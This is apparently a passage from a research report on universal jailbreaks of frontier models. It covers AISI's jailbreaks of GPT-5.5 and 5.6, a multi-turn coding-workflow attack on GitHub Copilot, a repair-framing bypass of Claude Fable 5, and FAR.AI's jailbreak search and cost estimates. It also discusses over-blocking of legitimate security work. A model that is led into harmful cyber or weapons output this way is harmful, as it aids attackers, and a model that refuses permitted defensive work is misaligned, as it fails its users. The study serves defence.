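In August 2026, the company made this mode the default for most individual and team subscribers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that none of 720 injection attempts in an outside evaluation succeeded against its newest models with auto mode on. The average success rate was only 0.09% with the mode off, so the evaluation mainly measures the models' own resistance and gives almost no evidence of what the check adds. A more informative trial by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The check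 missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it, partly by studying some of the same attacks.

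## Universal jailbreaks found in agents that write and run code

Anthropic's contests tested whether a user could get a chatbot to answer eight or ten questions. But someone who wants to break into a company's network needs an agent that will look for weaknesses, write code to exploit them, run it, and keep going when an attempt fails. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks that kept working throughout this kind of task in two successive generations of OpenAI's models. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London got GitHub Copilot, a coding agent, to write harmful material that the same underlying models had refused to provide when asked directly.

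In all of these tests, the attacker was the user, who controlled every user message and could spread an attack over many turns. Someone who plants text in a file for another person's agent to read has neither advantage, so a jailbreak that works when the user sends it may fail as injected text.

### Why long tasks make universality matter more

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on three models the company released in July, explains why OpenAI worries more about universal jailbreaks than single-task bypasses in cybersecurity. Serious hacking with an agent takes dozens to hundreds of turns. OpenAI argues that if an attacker needed a separate jailbreak for each turn, the agent would do the job worse and the attacker's costs would rise exponentially.

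Whether the attacker's effort rises that fast depends on what happens after a block. If a single block ends the attempt, the arithmetic matches Anthropic's model of a many-step project. An attack that gets past the safeguards on 99% of turns finishes a 100-turn task 37% of the time and needs about three attempts on average. At 95%, the chance falls to 0.6% and the average rises to about 170 attempts. But if the attacker can retry the blocked turn, a 95% rate means taking about 105 turns instead of 100, which is little deterrent. OpenAI can restrict or ban accounts that repeatedly attempt forbidden work, so an attacker who keeps retrying risks losing access.

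The GPT-5.6 safeguards have several layers. OpenAI trains the models to refuse. In the two more capable models, Sol and Terra, classifiers also monitor the model's internal signals as it writes and can pause the reply while a separate check determines whether to block it. For all three models, a fast classifier flags messages on sensitive topics and passes them to a slower reasoning model, which checks whether they break the rules.

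On a deliberately difficult test set, this monitoring caught 80.6% of the high-risk cyber examples and 94.8% of the biological ones. If the misses were independent, an attacker would get three cyber examples in a row past the monitor less than 1% of the time. A universal jailbreak undermines that protection because a trick that gets past the monitor once will probably get past it again on the next turn.

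### Six hours against GPT-5.5

The UK AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in about six hours of work, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak drew out forbidden content on every malicious cyber query in the test (U(a) = 1), including when the model worked as an agent over many turns. OpenAI supplied the queries, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, so the testers can't have inflated the result by choosing requests that the company never meant to block.

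OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. The institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked, including whether it stopped the jailbreak, because of a configuration problem.

Six hours is close to the more than seven hours the institute needed for the harder to jailbreak of the two systems it compared in 2025, although the two efforts may have involved different kinds of request. There is little reason to expect models to resist jailbreaks better just because they become more capable. Davies reports that capability scores account for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), and he attributes the progress so far to developers' investment in safeguards.

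A jailbreak is more useful to an attacker when the model is more capable. In a separate part of the evaluation, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in two of ten attempts. The institute estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders or security monitoring, and the institute didn't claim that an ordinary user could reproduce the result. GPT-5.6 Sol later completed the same simulation in seven of ten attempts, so a jailbreak of similar breadth would give an attacker a considerably more useful agent than it would have a few months earlier.

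### Automated search and expert testers

OpenAI used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours, or about 80 years on a single chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The methods included optimisation, reinforcement learning (in which an attacking system learns from its successes), and searches that use extra computation while making an attack.

A jailbreak isn't much use to a hacker if it makes the model worse at hacking. The disguises that Anthropic tested on Claude Opus 4 had this drawback. OpenAI tested for the same problem by running its jailbreaks on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. An attack counted as a success only if the model finished the task, which could require evading the safeguards across hundreds of tool calls.

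| GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Without the jailbreak | 83.6% |
| Best jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| Best jailbreak, safeguards as first tested | 10.0% |
| Best jailbreak, after further fixes | 0% |

The jailbreak barely reduced the model's skill, so the protection came from the blocking. The attack's 10% success rate is for whole tasks, and the rate for each step must have been far higher. Still, 10% falls well short of "most" requests, even though OpenAI calls the attack universal. With the safeguards on, the attack solved about 12% as many tasks as it did with blocking off. If a typical task took 200 tool calls and a single block ended it, the attack would have needed to evade the safeguards on about 98.9% of calls. This is only a rough estimate, because it assumes that blocks are independent of each other, and real ones aren't. It suggests that an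 attack with a low success rate on CyberGym could still succeed regularly on shorter tasks.

The final 0% shows that OpenAI's fixes stopped the attack that had prompted them, but not whether they would stop a new one. OpenAI also asked four private red-teaming organisations to look for new attacks, and they began testing on 3 June 2026 and continued for more than a month. They looked for attacks that worked on several examples, and OpenAI then tried those attacks on longer agent tasks. OpenAI says it mitigated everything the organisations found before launch.

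The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round, often within hours. It reported them to OpenAI, which then strengthened the system. Some of the jailbreaks let the model carry out long agent tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and appeared not to reduce its performance on public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI says that by launch it had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks reported. The institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

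Unlike outside attackers, the testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning, knew the exact wording of its policy, and saw immediately how the classifiers labelled each attempt. An outside attacker would probably need much longer than a few hours and might lose several accounts along the way. But there are many more outside attackers than testers, and they have no deadline.

I would put more weight on the repeated success than on the hours.

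The institute kept finding new jailbreaks after OpenAI had responded to the old ones, which suggests that the fixes addressed only part of the underlying weakness. OpenAI doesn't say how long each round took. Rising times would be good evidence that each fix made the next jailbreak harder to find.

In earlier joint testing, the institute submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI used a set of the institute's universal jailbreaks to measure and improve its monitoring. Keeping old attacks as tests stops a developer from reintroducing a weakness by accident, but it can't reveal attacks nobody has found yet.

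### What refusal scores say about Astra

A model can do very well on ordinary refusal tests and still be easy for an expert to jailbreak. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on an August update, the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.1% on cyber refusal tests based on real traffic and 99.8% on synthetic ones. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was still running that version after the update. The institute found universal jailbreaks in this generation in every round.

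Models look less safe in tests that include jailbreak attempts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%. The improvement matters because Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cyber capability. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

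The 91.5% refusal rate is an average over many attacks. It could come from a test set in which every attack occasionally works, or from one in which about one attack in twelve works every time. Only the second would contain a universal jailbreak. Attackers can also retry. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried ten times against a 91.5% refusal rate would succeed at least once 59% of the time.

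OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests that address some of these problems. Half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacking system that OpenAI hadn't used in training, so Astra couldn't do well just by recognising familiar attacks. Another test let attackers adapt over several turns and counted the model as safe only if it withstood every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on both. These tests left out the production classifiers, so an attacker would face more obstacles in the released product. OpenAI also says it retested jailbreaks from earlier rounds and ran new automated searches.

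OpenAI measures prompt injection separately. In its tests of hostile instructions in third-party content, resistance rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra. The attacker in those tests controls a single message, so the figures don't measure resistance to a user who can attack over a whole conversation.

### GitHub Copilot: from 8 answers to 816

The most lopsided result comes from Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Refused in Chat, Written in Code*. Between April and June 2026, they tested GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio Code, a widely used code editor, with four models from Anthropic and Google. They used 204 harmful requests from three public benchmarks; 78 came from a benchmark of harmful programming tasks, and the rest came from two that cover harmful behaviour more broadly.

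Kumar and Maple tried every request on every model in four ways. They asked directly in chat, had the agent read the request from a data file, and asked for the harmful material as part of a single code edit. In the fourth, they followed a fixed script that spread the request over a longer stretch of ordinary development work. The user supplied the harmful questions but none of the answers.

| Model | Harmful answers in each single-step setup | Harmful answers in the longer workflow |
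|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 of 204 | 204 of 204 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 204 | 204 of 204 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2 of 204 | 204 of 204 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 204 | 204 of 204 |
| Total | 8 of 816 | 816 of 816 |

An answer counted as a success only if it was specific and usable and did what the request asked. Partial answers and general discussion counted as failures. Two experts independently judged all 816 workflow answers to be successes, without knowing which model had written each one. Because neither expert rejected any, their agreement doesn't show how strictly they would have judged a borderline answer. The standard is still much stricter than counting every answer that isn't a refusal as a success.

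The harmful answers first appeared after about six exchanges. Kumar and Maple didn't try to minimize that number, so an attacker might need fewer. They withheld the exact prompts and harmful outputs. Help Net Security's *Your coding agent says no in chat and yes in the code* reports that they told the affected companies about their findings.

### Whether the Copilot attack is universal

The attack meets the definition of a universal jailbreak. The same script worked on every request, with only the request changing, so U(a) = 1 for each model. Leaving out the eight requests that got through in each single-step setup, which the models might have answered anyway, still gives 808 successes in 808 attempts. The attack also worked on all four models without being redesigned.

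In Kumar and Maple's study, every instruction came from the user. They explicitly excluded instructions planted in outside documents or tool outputs, and they studied only one coding agent.

The 816 successes are weaker evidence of reliability than they look. The researchers started a fresh session for each combination of model and setup, which suggests that many requests shared a session. Once a model had written several harmful answers, it may have been more likely to write the next. This doesn't count against universality, because a session that stays open to any request would still be useful to an attacker. But the results don't show how often the attack would succeed if repeated from the start in a new session.

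Also, the agent only wrote harmful text into a file, and a person would still have had to use it to carry out the harmful acts. The institute's GPT-5.6 jailbreaks are more worrying in this respect, because some kept working while the model carried out long hacking tasks. Kumar and Maple tested a broader set of requests, and their result holds for models from two companies, but they didn't measure whether a jailbroken agent could finish a difficult task.

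### Do agents refuse less than chatbots?

Kumar and Maple conclude that the development workflow caused the failure. In their comparison, neither putting a request in a file nor asking for a code edit made any difference by itself, which rules out two simpler explanations. But all three comparison setups took a single step, while the workflow took several, and attacks that build up over an ordinary conversation can also weaken a chatbot's refusals. Without an equally long attack in plain chat, we can't tell how much of the effect came from the coding environment and how much from the extra turns.

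Earlier research they cite gives some reason to think the environment affects whether models comply with harmful requests. One study found that models that refused harmful requests in chat could be made to comply when operating a web browser. Tests with RedCode, a benchmark for coding agents, found that agents accepted dangerous operations more readily in code than in ordinary language. On JAWS-Bench, another benchmark, coding agents became more vulnerable as they moved from a bare prompt to a fuller workspace.

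Kumar and Maple propose that a model in the middle of a project treats a harmful request as part of the work, so refusing looks like failing to finish. This explanation fits their results, but they didn't examine the models' internal workings or test it against other explanations. Running the same script in other coding agents, which they suggest as a next step, would help show how much the results depend on the model and how much on the software around it.

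A safeguard that checks only the chat can miss harmful material that the agent writes to a file. Kumar and Maple recommend inspecting the files an agent produces and monitoring the whole session, because no single turn contains the entire harmful goal. OpenAI already runs automated checks for unsafe patterns across conversations. But security researchers also handle harmful material in long coding sessions, and a monitor strict enough to stop the Copilot attack could easily block their work too.

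## The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a jailbreak that Anthropic called "narrow" and "non-universal" led the US government to put export controls on two of the company's models. Anthropic then had to turn both off for everyone. Until then, only testers and developers had much reason to care whether a jailbreak was universal.

### From launch to return

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that block hacking requests. It gave access to Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work.

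On Thursday evening, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told senior officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. At 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive barring all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended the models for all customers. Willison's script, which contacted Fable 5 about once a minute, stopped getting answers at 9:59pm.

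*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use. On 26 June, the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

### What Amazon's researchers found

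Amazon has declined to discuss the details. The fullest public account is *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* by Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. Anthropic showed her the research paper privately, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it.

By her account, the researchers gathered open-source code with publicly known flaws and wrote new code with deliberate flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and a Claude Opus model to review the code for security problems, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to repair the code instead and, in several manual steps, turned the output into scripts for testing the repairs.

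Anthropic gives a similar account but adds that, in one case, Fable 5 wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The two descriptions may refer to the same thing, because a common way to test a repair is to try to exploit the flaw again. The same test demonstrates an exploit when run on the unrepaired program.

Anthropic first replied publicly to the government on the day of the directive. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the evidence as a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" that had turned up a few minor flaws, all already known. The company said other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass.

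Anthropic later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all identify the flaws described in Amazon's report. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

These tests are good evidence that Amazon's examples gave an attacker nothing new, although Anthropic ran them itself. They are weaker evidence about the method because they covered only the flaws in Amazon's report. Known and planted flaws are useful for checking a safeguard because the researchers already have the right answers, but many models can find flaws of that kind. The tests can't settle the more important question of whether the same method would have let someone use Fable 5 to find a serious flaw that weaker models miss.

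Dozens of security practitioners signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that they believe other commercial and open models could reproduce the findings. Their experience with these models gives their view some weight, but Moussouris notes that her fellow signatories hadn't read the paper.

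### The government's case

David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, defended the decision in a post on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said a partner trusted by both sides had broken the guardrails between the public model and Mythos's cyber capabilities. By his account, the administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks said the government then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and hoped to lift them once Anthropic had patched the flaw.

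Sacks also accused the company of inconsistency. He argued that Anthropic had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, so it could not credibly dismiss a bypass that let people operate one. He denied any connection with Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models.

This argument holds even if the jailbreak wasn't universal. An administration official told Axios that no other model on the market reached the level Mythos had set. If that was right, a small gap in Fable 5's safeguards could be more dangerous than a large one in a weaker model's. Officials could also reasonably prefer to take the model offline while they checked how large the gap was, since they couldn't undo an attack in the meantime.

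Much of what happened before the directive rests on the word of one side or the other.

| Question | Administration's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| How much warning did Anthropic get? | Officials spent nearly 24 hours urging it to withdraw the model | It got 90 minutes' notice on Friday afternoon and no details of the threat |
| Did it refuse to fix the jailbreak? | Amodei refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model | The finding was minor and didn't justify a recall |
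| Had a China-linked group gained access? | Officials suspected that one had | The White House never raised this in talks about the jailbreak |

The 24-hour figure comes from officials who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model*. If it is accurate, officials must have contacted Anthropic almost as soon as Amazon contacted them. The 90-minute figure comes from an unnamed source at Anthropic. Both could be roughly true if the earlier conversations were about a jailbreak and only the Friday afternoon call described it as a national security threat.

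Sacks presented his post as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so he may not have heard the alleged refusal himself. Both sides agree that officials wanted the model withdrawn and that Anthropic thought the finding too minor to justify a withdrawal. It is less clear whether Amodei refused to fix the bypass or refused only to take the model offline while his staff worked on a fix. In its statement, Anthropic objects to a recall but doesn't mention a request for a fix.

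The suspicion about China is the weakest part of the government's case. It became public through unnamed sources who spoke to the news site Semafor, and Nolan notes that the evidence for it was unclear.

### Was the jailbreak "non-universal"?

Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes a launch-day post by Davies reporting that the UK AI Security Institute had made "substantial progress" towards one. Within a few hours, his team had a jailbreak that drew malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, it sometimes got an agent to carry out several steps of malicious work.

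SiliconANGLE suggested that this jailbreak had prompted the directive, but Anthropic later confirmed that Amazon's report had. From the public descriptions, the institute's jailbreak sounds more serious than Amazon's. It produced openly malicious material and had begun to work on an agent, whereas Amazon's researchers got the model to repair and test code.

Whether Amazon's method was universal depends on the set of requests, Q, used to calculate U(a). If Q covers everything that Fable 5's cyber classifiers are meant to block, such as writing ransomware, tampering with logs and breaking into networks, a method that only gets code repaired would score close to zero. But if Q consists of requests to find flaws in a hundred programs, the same method might score very highly.

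The label is correct by Anthropic's own definition, which requires a jailbreak to unblock "a wide range of cyber capabilities". An attacker who only wants to find flaws in other people's software doesn't need a wide range, but would need other help to turn those flaws into a complete attack.

### Why repairs are hard to police

A coding agent has to find a flaw before it can repair it, and the repair shows where the flaw was. Anthropic acknowledges that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a security patch. A safeguard that blocks searches for flaws but allows repairs therefore still lets users get much of the same information.

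Blocking repairs as well would make the product far less useful. Moussouris describes finding flaws, fixing them and testing the fixes as the most valuable thing AI can do for defenders. Willison says that coding models exist partly to fix bugs, and that security bugs are the most important ones to fix. Amazon's method worked on only one kind of task, but that task is central to what people use a coding agent for.

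Anthropic responds that its classifiers have what it calls a safety margin. They block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Some jailbreaks therefore unlock only work that the company would have been willing to allow, and Anthropic says Amazon's is one of them.

Most of the reported behaviour fits that description. In categories published after the relaunch, Anthropic classifies repairing known flaws as benign and finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk. The exploit demonstration fits less well, because Anthropic puts exploit development in a higher-risk category and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. A script for testing a patch may not count as exploit development, but an official might understandably have thought it did.

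Moussouris goes further than Anthropic and denies that there was any bypass. But Fable 5 refused to look for security problems, then did closely related work when the researchers asked in another way. This was a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, even if it was harmless.

### The new classifier and its cost

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic worked with the government to train another classifier to target the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

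The 99% figure applies to one known technique. Tom's Hardware notes that Fable 5 can still identify the flaws in the report, because the classifier only intercepts the request. Before the relaunch, Moussouris had argued that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without weakening the model for defenders. The new classifier is consistent with her argument, because Anthropic concedes that it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

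Anthropic hasn't said how large that increase is. Fable 5 was already cautious at launch, and security workers joked online that it wouldn't do basic defensive tasks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, estimated that its safeguards for cyber, biology and frontier model work fired on roughly 5% of a user's ordinary queries. At that rate, someone who sent 20 queries would have a 64% chance of at least one interruption, if each query carried the same independent risk. In practice, security workers would see far more interruptions and most other users far fewer.

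The fallback to Opus 4.8 makes this burden on programmers harder to justify. Anthropic's tests showed that Opus 4.8 can find every flaw in Amazon's report, so switching to it barely hinders an attacker looking for those flaws. The classifier protects people only if the same technique would also have exposed flaws that Fable 5 can find and Opus 4.8 can't. If Anthropic was right that the jailbreak was harmless, the classifier prevents very little harm.

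Anthropic later loosened the rules, writing in its September system card that Fable 5.1 will allow vulnerability discovery in source code, as Claude Opus 5 already did. Less than three months earlier, Fable 5 had gone offline worldwide because of a method for getting it to do a version of this.

### Breadth and severity

Anthropic made two arguments that are easy to run together. It said that Amazon's jailbreak was narrow, and that it gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. The first is about breadth, which U(a) measures. The second is about severity, or how much harm a jailbreak makes possible. A rough measure of severity would add up the extra harm from each success:

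S(a) = Σ [harm possible with the model's answer to q − harm possible without it]

The sum runs over every request q in Q on which the attack succeeds. Suppose a jailbreak works on nine out of ten requests, but an attacker could get equally good answers from a model that is free to download. The jailbreak then has a U(a) of 0.9 and an S(a) of zero. If another jailbreak works on just one of the ten requests but reveals an unknown flaw in software that hospitals depend on, its U(a) is 0.1, but its S(a) could be enormous.

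Nobody can calculate S(a) precisely, but the formula helps show where the two sides disagreed. Sacks was worried about severity, so he had no reason to find the jailbreak's narrowness reassuring. Anthropic's better reply was that weaker models could do the same work, which would make every term in the sum close to zero. That reply holds for the flaws Amazon's researchers used, but officials were worried about what else the method might get from a model they considered more capable than any other on the market.

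Breadth still matters, because each additional task that a jailbreak unlocks is another chance to do serious harm, and it affects what a government can reasonably demand. Anthropic warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases. The UK institute's findings support this, since it had found even universal jailbreaks in every system covered by its 2025 report. But the administration's official told Axios that the concern applied to models at the level of Mythos or above, so the administration wasn't proposing to recall every model with a narrow jailbreak.

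Anthropic has since accepted that a narrow jailbreak can be serious. Its draft severity scale, published after Fable 5 returned, lets graders raise a jailbreak's rating because of a single dangerous output, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.

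## Two ways to grade a jailbreak

The dispute over Fable 5 was about how broad and how severe a jailbreak was, and neither side had an agreed measure of either. Besides Anthropic's own draft scale, two proposals have appeared since. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, published a leaderboard that ranks leading models by how many universal jailbreaks its staff could find and how much each one cost. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published a framework for rating how dangerous a single jailbreak is. FAR.AI's test measures only breadth, which is one of four scores in the Forum's framework.

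### How FAR.AI searched

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) started with 67 jailbreak techniques, most adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three of these can carry a harmful request on their own, for example by presenting it as part of a fictional document. The other 44 strengthen an attack, for example by disguising the text or adding a follow-up message. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways.

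The researchers used the same 1,500 combinations against every model. They drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose the other 500, favouring techniques that had worked before. The red-teamer didn't tailor them to any model or domain.

The harmful requests covered five domains, with 72 requests in each: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half the requests asked for technical details with little legitimate use, and the other half openly stated a harmful aim. Testing every combination on every request would have taken 540,000 conversations per model, so the researchers dropped weak attacks early. An attack had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 new ones, before the researchers tested it on all 72. They counted it as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least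 54 of the 72 (75%).

In other words, an attack had to reach a U(a) of at least 0.75, with Q limited to a single domain. This threshold is closer to the ordinary meaning of "most requests" than the rule in Anthropic's bounty, which required an attack to get an answer to every question. The early rounds reject few good attacks, since an attack that works on exactly 75% of requests would survive the first round 97% of the time.

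Three automated graders checked whether each reply complied, whether it addressed the request, and whether it contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist. FAR.AI's red-teamers then judged 600 replies themselves. The automated graders had wrongly passed 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the real successes, so the counts of universal jailbreaks are probably too low. Nobody checked whether the harmful details were correct. Timm and colleagues cite research suggesting that jailbreaks no longer reduce the most capable models' accuracy by much, and OpenAI's tests of a jailbroken GPT-5.6 Sol on hacking tasks also suggest this.

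### Hundreds of jailbreaks, or none

The table shows how many of the combinations were universal in at least one domain. The last column is the average cost of finding one by random search.

| Model | Random (of 1,000) | Expert-guided (of 500) | Total | Cost per find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
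| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the red-teamer's combinations were universal, compared with about 6% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 2%. The red-teamer's combinations were also more likely to work in three or more domains.

The 448 successes on Grok reflect fewer than 448 separate weaknesses, because the red-teamer kept reusing a small set of effective techniques. The expert attacks also seem to have exploited the same weak points as random search. Across the ten combinations of these two models and the five domains, the success rates of expert and random-search attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93.

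Ten of the red-teamer's attacks were universal in biology on Grok 4.3, but none of those ten were universal in biology on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the newer model was about as vulnerable as its predecessor, or more so. FAR.AI also tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreaks for either.

Random search found none in biology on any of the four models in the table. One likely reason is filtering. When the researchers sent the biology requests without a jailbreak, each company's system blocked more than 80% of them before the model wrote anything. The systems around Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked none of the cyber requests this way. GPT-5.6 Sol also resisted the search in chemistry, even though its system blocked under 3% of those requests in advance, so other safeguards must have protected it.

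Grading errors may also have hidden some biology jailbreaks, because the graders missed a third of the real successes in that domain. If they missed that share for every attack, a perfect biology jailbreak would score about 67% and fall short of the threshold. The ten jailbreaks found on Grok 4.3 show that the error wasn't that large for every attack, but the counts of zero in biology are still less certain than those in cyber, where the graders missed 11% of real successes.

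FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked on Grok in every domain. The paper contradicts this, since it reports no universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 in biology.

The leaderboard also doesn't measure how strong safeguards affect ordinary users. Every request in the test is harmful, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Claude Fable 5's system blocked all 360 requests before the model could reply, but the test can't show how many legitimate questions from chemists or security workers it would have blocked too.

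### What a jailbreak costs

The headline figures are what FAR.AI spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This implies that the search cost about $3,700 on Grok ($58 × 63) and $5,000 on Gemini ($278 × 18). These sums cover the companies' charges for using the models. An attacker without FAR.AI's tools would also have to build some.

A simple average makes a model look cheaper to break if most of the finds are near-duplicates. Timm and colleagues therefore make a second estimate, for an attacker who tests combinations one at a time and stops at the first universal jailbreak. With their standard settings, it comes to:

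cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (1 ÷ u) × r

Here c is the price of one query, and s is the average chance that a combination passes a quick screen of eight requests. Each combination that passes is tested on 95 more requests, because it takes 103 in all to be statistically confident that an attack meets the 75% threshold. u is the average chance that a combination passes both tests, so the attacker expects to try 1 ÷ u combinations. The last term, r, raises the cost when the successful attacks resemble one another.

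Suppose a query costs 2 cents, 10% of combinations pass the screen, and 2% pass both tests. Testing a combination then takes 17.5 queries on average, which costs 35 cents. The attacker has to try an average of 50 combinations, which costs $17.50. If the successful attacks overlap so much that r is 2, the estimate rises to $35.

The estimated cost of a jailbreak depends heavily on the method used to calculate it. For cyber jailbreaks of Grok 4.5, the simple average is $24, according to FAR.AI's announcement. The second estimate is $206, or $954 if the attacker skips the screen and runs the full test on every combination. But the order of the models stayed the same when the researchers varied the settings, including the threshold for universality, which they varied from 60% to 90%.

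When a search finds nothing, u appears to be zero and the cost becomes infinite. The researchers instead work out how common universal jailbreaks could be without turning up in the sample. If 0.3% of all combinations were universal, the chance of drawing 1,000 at random and missing every one would be:

(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

So they can be 95% confident that the true share is below about 0.3%, and that an attacker would need to try at least 333 combinations on average. The $14,200 figure comes from this calculation, and is the minimum an attacker would expect to spend, not what FAR.AI spent on failed attempts. The paper gives the same minimum for Fable 5 and Sol in all five domains, and for Grok and Gemini in biology, so it doesn't show which of them is hardest to break.

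The minimum also applies only to random draws from this set of techniques. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies because running them on thousands of combinations would have been too expensive. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* reports that Adam Gleave, one of the paper's authors, describes the test as easier than it could have been.

Other people have broken models that passed FAR.AI's test. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in about six hours of expert work, although OpenAI changed the model's safeguards before FAR.AI tested it. An AI Frontiers article, co-written by someone who worked on FAR.AI's research, mentions another that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. All 500 expert-guided attacks failed against Sol. This is better evidence of its strength than the dollar figure because the same attacks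 did so well against Grok and Gemini, though all 500 were fixed in advance.

Adaptive attacks can change which models look safe. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes how the networking company Cisco tested 15 closed models. About 18% of single-message attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 73% of attacks that developed over a conversation. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly against single messages but had the lowest failure rate in conversations, about 8%. Still, the Claude models (11% to 16%) and GPT-5.4 (nearly 25%) withstood conversational attacks much better than Gemini 3 Pro or Grok 4.1 Fast, which failed 88% of the time with its reasoning mode off. This fits the divide FAR.AI found, even though Cisco tested older models.

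FAR.AI has promised to update the leaderboard as companies release new models. The results above date from June and July 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon came out, so they are a poor guide to which company is ahead now.

### The Frontier Model Forum's four scores

FAR.AI counts every universal jailbreak the same way, whether it exposes a dangerous ability or one that attackers could get from a free tool. The Frontier Model Forum tries to separate these cases. Its executive director lists six member companies (Meserole, 2026): Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, isn't among them.

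Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares the Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework to CVSS, the standard system for rating flaws in software. Version 1.0 covers only cyber jailbreaks. The Forum invited comments until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on the ratings before then. Graders give a jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3:

| Score | What 0 means | What 3 means |
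|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | Attacks about as capable as the model could manage with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works without redesign in at least two unrelated kinds of cyber operation |
| Ease of deployment | A highly skilled person has to steer it | A novice can use it with little effort to automate an attack |
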